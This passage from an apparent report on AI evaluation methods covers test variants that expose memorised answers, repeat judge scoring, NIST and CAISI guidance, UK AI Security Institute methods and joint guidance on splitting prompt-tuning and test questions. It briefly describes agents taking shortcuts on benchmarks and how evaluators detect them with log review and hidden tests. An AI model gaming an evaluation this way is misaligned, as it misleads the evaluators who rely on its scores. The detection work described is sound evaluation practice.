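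Variants of a test can reveal memorised answers that repeating the same test would miss. A model that has memorised an answer will give it every time, but it should fail if a small change makes a different answer right. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of how robots behave around people, gave models social rules and then reversed them. Models passed 57 times under the original rules, and in 56 of those cases they also passed under the reversed rules. They were therefore almost certainly following the rules they had been given instead of relying on habit.

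Scoring the same run twice can also separate the grader's inconsistency from the agent's. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) had an LLM judge score the same records of research agents twice, then compared the gap between the two scores with the gap between two runs of the same agent. The gap between runs was larger on eight of ten measures. On the other two, the judge's repeat scores differed at least as much as the runs did, so a difference between runs on those measures could be entirely due to the judge.

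Running every task four times takes about four times as much compute, and writing good variants takes work. Neither repeated runs nor variants help with a fault that has the same effect every time. An agent that always uses the broken file reader's output without checking it will report $51,000 in every run.

### Official guidance

In the United States, most official guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices in January 2026 for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *New Report* presents a companion document on statistics, which separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general.

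To prevent and detect shortcuts, CAISI recommends reviewing logs with several language models, giving those models the intended solution, and adding tests that the agent can't see. It also advises evaluators to state the rules in the prompt and enforce them. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' logs that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been allowing it. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow access. NIST now runs its coding evaluations offline and encourages evaluators to publish their logs, or at least their settings and review methods.

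NIST's recent documents use the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* asked for comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

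The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its evaluation methods on its *Science of Evaluations* page. They include a protocol for getting a model's best performance and a statistical framework for checking LLM judges. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the institute argues that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether better engineering would let a model solve more tasks.

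Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued *Best Practice* (2026) as joint guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to start with small runs, repeat each question, report margins of error, and keep complete logs of both the model and any LLM judge. It also advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a large difference may mean the model is running in a degraded state. This comparison would be an easy check for serving bugs like Anthropic's, although random variation could hide a small drop and a difference in prompts could cause a false alarm.

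The network also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, then 70 to 80% of the set for adjustments and 20 to 30% for the final test. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 tasks for the final score, too few to detect a small regression reliably.

The guidance doesn't cover agents in detail and refers readers to other documents, including the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It also doesn't specify which of its practices an evaluator with a small budget should prioritize.
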